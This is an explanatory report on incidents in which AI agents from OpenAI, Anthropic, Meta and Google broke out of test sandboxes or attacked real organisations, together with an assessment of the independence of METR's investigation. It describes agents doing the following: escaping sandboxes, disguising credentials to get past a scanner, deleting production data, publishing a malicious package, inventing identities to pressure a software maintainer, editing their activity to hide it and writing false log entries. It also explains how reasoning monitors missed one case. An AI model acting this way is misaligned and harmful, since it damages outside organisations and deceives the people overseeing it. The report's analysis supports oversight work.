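An OpenAI model had broken out of a sandbox before July, and models from Anthropic, Meta and Google have broken into real companies' systems during tests. These cases were all much smaller than the Hugging Face breach. But they count against part of OpenAI's claim that the breach was an "outlier scenario", because models exceeded the limits set for them to finish a task in several quite different settings.

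### Earlier failures inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) came out on 20 July, the day before the company admitted responsibility for the breach. The post is about a separate case, involving a model that OpenAI's staff were using, and doesn't mention Hugging Face or ExploitGym.

The model can work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The post does not say how this model is related to the one used in the breach. They were probably different, because OpenAI seems to have begun training the one used in the breach only on 11 June, if Willison's reading of the Black Hat talk is right.

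Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when a sandbox blocked them. This model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI paused staff access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reads a whole session instead of single actions. It restored limited access several weeks before the post appeared.

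The only sandbox escape that OpenAI describes in detail happened in a test, not while staff were using the model. The task came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest instructs entrants to submit on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions instead, spending an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then submitting its entry. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records credit it.

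This did little harm, and the conflicting instructions partly excuse it. But the task had nothing to do with hacking, the model had already solved it, and OpenAI mentions no messages from other agents. Of the three conditions in OpenAI's "outlier" argument, only persistence was clearly present.

Another case more closely resembles the July breach. The model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem, and tried to get them from the system that ran the evaluation. When an automated scanner blocked it, the model disguised the credential it was using and openly told the user that it was doing so to get around the scanner. OpenAI does not say whether the model obtained the solutions.

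OpenAI then replayed some of the failures with its new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other machines and tried to enter those of other employees, without a good reason. This case looks less minor after 19 July, when agents spread from machine to machine through OpenAI's research cluster.

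The post also reports that this model has not seriously circumvented safeguards since staff regained access, but that covers only its use by staff. Agents running on models under test had taken over part of OpenAI's infrastructure the day before.

### The second internal model on 19 July

OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on another internal model, from Astra's family, retook administrator control of the package repository using a key and tools that earlier agents had left behind. This makes it harder to attribute the July events to one model's training in persistence and teamwork.

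However, the second model used a break-in that others had prepared, so the episode doesn't show whether it would have managed one alone. The two models may also have trained on some of the same faulty tasks, which would give them shared habits despite their differences.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

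In all four, an agent had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Anthropic had told the agents that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The same outside company, Irregular, had built all the tests.

What the agents did next varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs it attacked the real one, recognised that it was real and carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data and, according to Anthropic's later account, deleted records.
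- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for software in the Python language. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.
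- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic considered the first three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

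Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit that it might do harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop was partly luck, since it continued the attack in most of the repeats. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

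Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Many of OpenAI's agents instead wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds and attacked it anyway. Biased reasoning may be harder to catch. Anthropic found that its new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen did catch it. OpenAI's encouraging results with chain-of-thought monitoring therefore depend partly on how openly its July agents wrote about what they were doing.

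Anthropic has also published the closest thing so far to an experiment on whether training causes such behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model trained on 80 real reinforcement learning tasks in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations that drew partly on the Hugging Face breach, the model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models went as far.

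This supports the view that rewarding cheating can produce break-outs, though a set of 80 tasks, all faulty, is much more extreme than any developer would use on purpose. Faulty tasks are also common outside OpenAI. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks in April, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking or being broken.

Milder incidents have continued. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from October, describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around data restrictions, exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server and evading the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic calls the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the four earlier incidents. Southern (2026)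 reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Meta and Google

Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems during testing. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", much as in the cases at other companies. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) attributes the model's internet access to an error by Meta's evaluation partner.

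Google's case became public in September. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google confirmed its Gemini models had broken into three companies' servers during a cybersecurity test in May, reportedly without retrieving any data. Irregular ran this test too, and had apparently misconfigured it.

One contractor was behind both Google's case and Anthropic's four, so these are not five independent failures of containment. They are better evidence about the models, because two developers had trained Claude and Gemini separately, and both models attacked real companies once somebody had left the connection open.

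### The British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own case in the last week of July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of two hacking exercises with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

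In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

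Cotra had suspected that the July agents would deceive people who stood between them and a passing score. In AISI's test, an agent tried to deceive a person who stood in its way, which is a serious counterexample to any hope that such agents will ignore people. The model was Anthropic's, so the test does not establish what OpenAI's would have done.

AISI also saw a small version of the message board. One agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

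### What the cases share

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have each published a detailed report, which makes a closer comparison possible.

| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, four incidents | AISI, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents had been told | To attack the target only through the assigned flaw | That they had no internet access; nothing about which systems were in scope | To solve the challenge; no rule against deceiving people |
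| Internet access | Gained by the agents through the package repository | Left open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| What they reached | Hugging Face's production systems, a Modal customer's container, user accounts and OpenAI's own cluster | Several outside organisations' systems, including production data | Real people and a public software project; the most serious attempts failed |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face; OpenAI separately noticed the attack on its own systems | Anthropic, when it searched old transcripts | AISI's security monitoring, on the fourth day |
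| Concealment | Aimed mostly at the automated scorer | None found | Fake identities and edited activity |

All three organisations were measuring hacking ability with the usual filters off. Their agents worked on hard tasks for a long time, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop them when they first went out of bounds. Investigators did not find an agent with a large aim of its own in any of the cases. The agents were trying to complete or pass the exercise. Anthropic points out that hacking tests are unusually likely to produce such behaviour because they reward persistence and getting around obstacles.

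The comparison also helps to test OpenAI's "outlier" argument. Anthropic's agents each worked alone, for 10 to 34 hours, and still broke into real companies. Several could not reach their intended target, which for an agent is much like having an impossible task. So agents can attack outsiders without encouragement from other agents, at least when they already have internet access.

OpenAI's case still differs from the others in two ways. Its agents had to break through a barrier to get out, while those at Anthropic and AISI had an outside connection from the start, as did Meta's and Google's, according to the published accounts. About 700 of OpenAI's agents also joined a single attack, sharing credentials and dividing the work, whereas Anthropic found no coordination and AISI saw only a few agents cooperate. The July attack was much more of an outlier in its size and organisation than in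 the agents' willingness to attack.

### Why the counts do not give a rate

Judging how common such behaviour is requires knowing how many runs gave an agent a real opportunity for it. The number of incidents is not enough, even when compared with the huge number of tests.

Anthropic's figures show the difficulty. Its July search found six offending runs among 141,006:

6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 1 in 23,500

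For its September report, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had seven offending runs in all:

7 ÷ 481,000,000 ≈ 1 in 69 million

The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because Anthropic added a vast number of transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to hacking, and not because the models had become safer. Even the first rate probably understates the risk, since it includes runs in which the agent solved its task quickly or never discovered that it was online.

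AISI's test comes closer to giving a usable rate because every agent had internet access. Agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs (8%). Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of its 35 (3%), while the other five models never did in a combined 44 runs. These numbers are small, so even if the runs were independent, Sol's one case in 35 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 15%. The runs were not fully independent, since some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

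Incidents can also be counted in different ways. The Hugging Face breach can be counted as one incident or as 700 participating agents, and AISI's case as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. Google's models entered three companies and Meta's entered one, but Google may have run many more tests, so this doesn't mean Gemini is three times as dangerous as Meta's models.

All the counts are also minimums. Anthropic missed a case in its first search, and the two victims it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions.

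Even a low rate would not be very comforting. If an agent broke into a real system in one of every 23,500 runs, a developer that ran a million similar tests would expect about 43 runs with such a break-in.

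## How complete and independent is the public record?

The public record covers in detail what the agents did from 8 to 13 July. It is much weaker on how OpenAI's models came to behave this way and how the company handled the warnings, because OpenAI holds most of that evidence and no outside investigator has reported on it.

Most of the record comes from four accounts. Hugging Face published its technical timeline on 27 July. OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation with Redwood Research followed on 26 August. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, by eight people, was published on 25 September. It reconstructs the breach from material the agents had left on the public internet.

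| Account | Evidence | What only it shows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own logs, and agents' logs recovered from the Modal customer's container | The attack on its systems, action by action | The agents' reasoning |
| OpenAI | Its own logs, transcripts and training records | The escapes before July, the training trends and the attack on its own cluster | The exact instructions it gave the agents |
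| METR | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | How the agents organised themselves and why they joined the attack | Nearly everything before 7 July and everything after 13 July |
| Swarm traces | More than 80,000 programs recovered from public links | What many of the agents' programs were meant to do | The agents' reasoning, and whether a given program worked |

### The two companies' accounts

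While locking the agents out, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agents' logs from the container at Modal and matched them against the company's own records. The staff could see what the agents did but not their reasoning. In the summary that Schneier reproduces, Hugging Face qualifies its explanation of the motive with "as far as we were able to infer". It also describes a single agent, whereas METR counted about 700. The agents probably looked like one attacker to Hugging Face because they shared one container as their base.

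No outside investigator has published a full check of how far the intrusion went. METR did not address that question, and it relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details. Hugging Face's finding that agents opened only five customer datasets therefore rests largely on its own investigation, and the company has an interest in the breach appearing small.

OpenAI had the most evidence and published relatively little of it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's 37-page report notably less technical than Hugging Face's timeline. The report omits the agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at the Black Hat conference. It also omits the prompt, and OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about it. METR has summarized the instructions, but the exact wording would help settle how far the agents were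 only doing what OpenAI had asked.

In a July update, OpenAI wrote that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping it check what the agents had done in its own network and in Hugging Face's. OpenAI's technical report does not reproduce CrowdStrike's conclusions, and describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts hired to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way because it can help keep the results confidential. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board also helped review the investigation. OpenAI calls the committee's oversight independent, although the committee is part of the same organisation.

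### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation is the only one in which outsiders read the agents' reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They could not query the internal research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

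METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate, for the analysis. The investigators used this access for the investigation itself, so it is a weak reason to suspect bias. But it made their work depend on OpenAI, which set the limit on how much text they could process per minute and raised it tenfold between the first visit and the last. OpenAI's filters against hacking also hindered their work, as other companies' filters had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters.

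On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. On the third they received 1,196, some of them already in the first set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Until then, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of the board's founder and of its successor. Greenblatt later wrote that their understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on this last visit. If OpenAI had not invited them back, METR would probably have published a seriously mistaken account in good faith.

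Three people could not have read the material in the time they had. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, each about three-quarters of a word. Take one of two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 100 hours to read it:

1,500,000 ÷ 250 = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours

Working 12 hours a day for six days, the three investigators had 216 hours between them, enough for two such transcripts.

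The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Spot-checks found serious errors. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors went unnoticed. Sol was also involved in the attack, which is another reason for caution. Repeating a sample of the analysis with another developer's model would show how much the choice of model affected the results.

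The evidence also has gaps. METR estimates it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, a day after agents took control of the cluster, so METR cannot rule out that the agents had changed something, though it considers this unlikely.

### What METR could not examine

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions and a period from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. METR saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the package repository.

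Six of the questions resembled ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question was reasonable, but it was also the most likely to produce an answer that helped OpenAI. METR concluded that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat, which fits OpenAI's argument that the breach needed unusual conditions.

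The agreement left out:

- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
- whether it belonged to a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well the safeguards worked
- how far the agents got into the systems they attacked
- how well OpenAI investigated the breach and planned its repairs

METR's work therefore bears mostly on one of the three main explanations, that the models were misaligned. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how the company had treated the warnings. It also did not check OpenAI's technical report, which it did not see before publication. The release of both reports on the same day does not imply that METR endorsed OpenAI's account.

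OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's text, apart from a general description of the terms. METR had quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times in a private report to the company. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase others. METR could still tell readers whether the cuts mattered, and it states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted.

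These terms were better than those for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

### How independent was the investigation?

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI with bringing in respected researchers but call the limits on their work "terrifying". They object that the company that built the models and let them escape also chose the investigators, controlled what they saw and will decide what to do about the findings. Cotra partly agrees, writing that the public should not have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because so much of it depended on AI.

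METR acknowledges that two pressures affected its judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions. It needs good working relationships with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. It also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but it stands by its substantive claims.

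The investigators did learn a great deal that nobody outside OpenAI could otherwise have known. OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. METR calls this an excellent precedent. METR also published findings that embarrassed OpenAI and contradicted the company on why the agents attacked.

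I think METR reached its own conclusions, but from evidence that OpenAI controlled. Readers can reasonably trust METR's account of what the transcripts contained. The evidence did not include training records or emails between OpenAI's staff, so readers cannot tell what METR would have found in them.

### A trail on the public internet

Swarm traces began after its three founders, who work at a startup called Parse, learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking into this, they came across shortened web links in which agents had stored pieces of their programs. Agents had created almost a million such links, which the team collected and used to reassemble more than 80,000 programs. The team also includes Jeffrey Ladish of the AI safety organisation Palisade Research.

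The team did not need OpenAI's permission and told the company only a day before publishing. It gave Hugging Face four days' notice and agreed to its requests to remove usernames and details of its infrastructure. Hugging Face confirmed that the programs matched those from its own investigation. It had known that the agents used link shorteners but not about this list of links, some of which contained its credentials. The links had stayed public for more than two months, though Hugging Face had revoked the credentials in July.

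The programs also show that agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their test and tried to query language models through the company's service. According to Swarm traces, the agents ignored clear signs from Hugging Face that the data they were taking was sensitive. This finding is useful because most of the evidence that agents knew they were out of bounds comes from transcripts OpenAI supplied.

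The team's claim that none of its details had been public is too strong. A month earlier, OpenAI's technical report had described agents combining several web services to get around the limits of their internet access, and METR had reported the agents' attempts to open accounts. The programs also show what the agents tried to do, but not whether it worked or why they wanted it. For instance, some programs were meant to remove traces of the agents' work, but they don't show whom the agents were hiding from, so they don't necessarily contradict METR's finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people.

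### Where the accounts differ

Some of the differences are easy to reconcile. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes Hugging Face as writing that the intruder spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, but the company's reconstruction covers about four and a half days. The longer period includes the agents' preparations at Modal. The time from the first theft of internal files, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, to the last recorded action, at 14:14 on 13 July, is 2.4 days.

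Confusing the two periods makes the attack look more intense than it was. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* puts all 17,600 or so actions into two and a half days. By the daily figures that noze gives, 3,779 of them took place on 9 July and 1,135 on 10 July:

3,779 + 1,135 = 4,914

That is 28% of the total, all of it before the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

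The two companies' records support each other on when the preparations started. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins at 02:28 on 9 July. OpenAI found that about an hour later, at 03:32, agents shared on their message board how to get into the Modal customer's application.

The number of exposed credentials is harder to settle. OpenAI reports 14 and METR reports two, and the agent that found them mentioned "multiple accounts" in its reasoning, which fits either number. OpenAI's figure is probably more reliable, because it comes with an exact time and METR added this episode after leaving OpenAI's offices, when it could no longer consult the transcripts. METR may have counted only the credentials it saw agents use.

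The accounts also differ on the main motive. Hugging Face and OpenAI describe an attempt to steal solutions, whereas METR concluded that most agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face had no access to the agents' reasoning, so its view adds little support to OpenAI's. OpenAI had access but does not explain why it reached a different conclusion from METR on the same day.

Another, less noticed disagreement concerns false log entries. METR found them in about 7% of its transcripts, but OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if METR received a different set of logs or the two organisations counted different things. Anyone relying on such logs in the next investigation would need to know which explanation is correct.

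### Outside scrutiny since the breach

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR set out what a thorough investigation would require. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, the investigation of the worst ones. Those researchers should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed.

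METR got most of the transcripts and interviews it needed, but it did not get the main model or the training data. In its proposal, METR had accepted that a full investigation might take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The August investigation was the narrower kind. For a fuller one, OpenAI would have to take the research model out of storage.

The US Federal Trade Commission, one of several government bodies that Nguyen and colleagues list as investigating OpenAI, can compel companies to hand over documents. OpenAI's internal records might show how its staff handled the warnings. But the commission usually deals with unfair or deceptive business practices, so it has no particular reason to find out how the models learned to behave as they did, and it may never publish what it receives.
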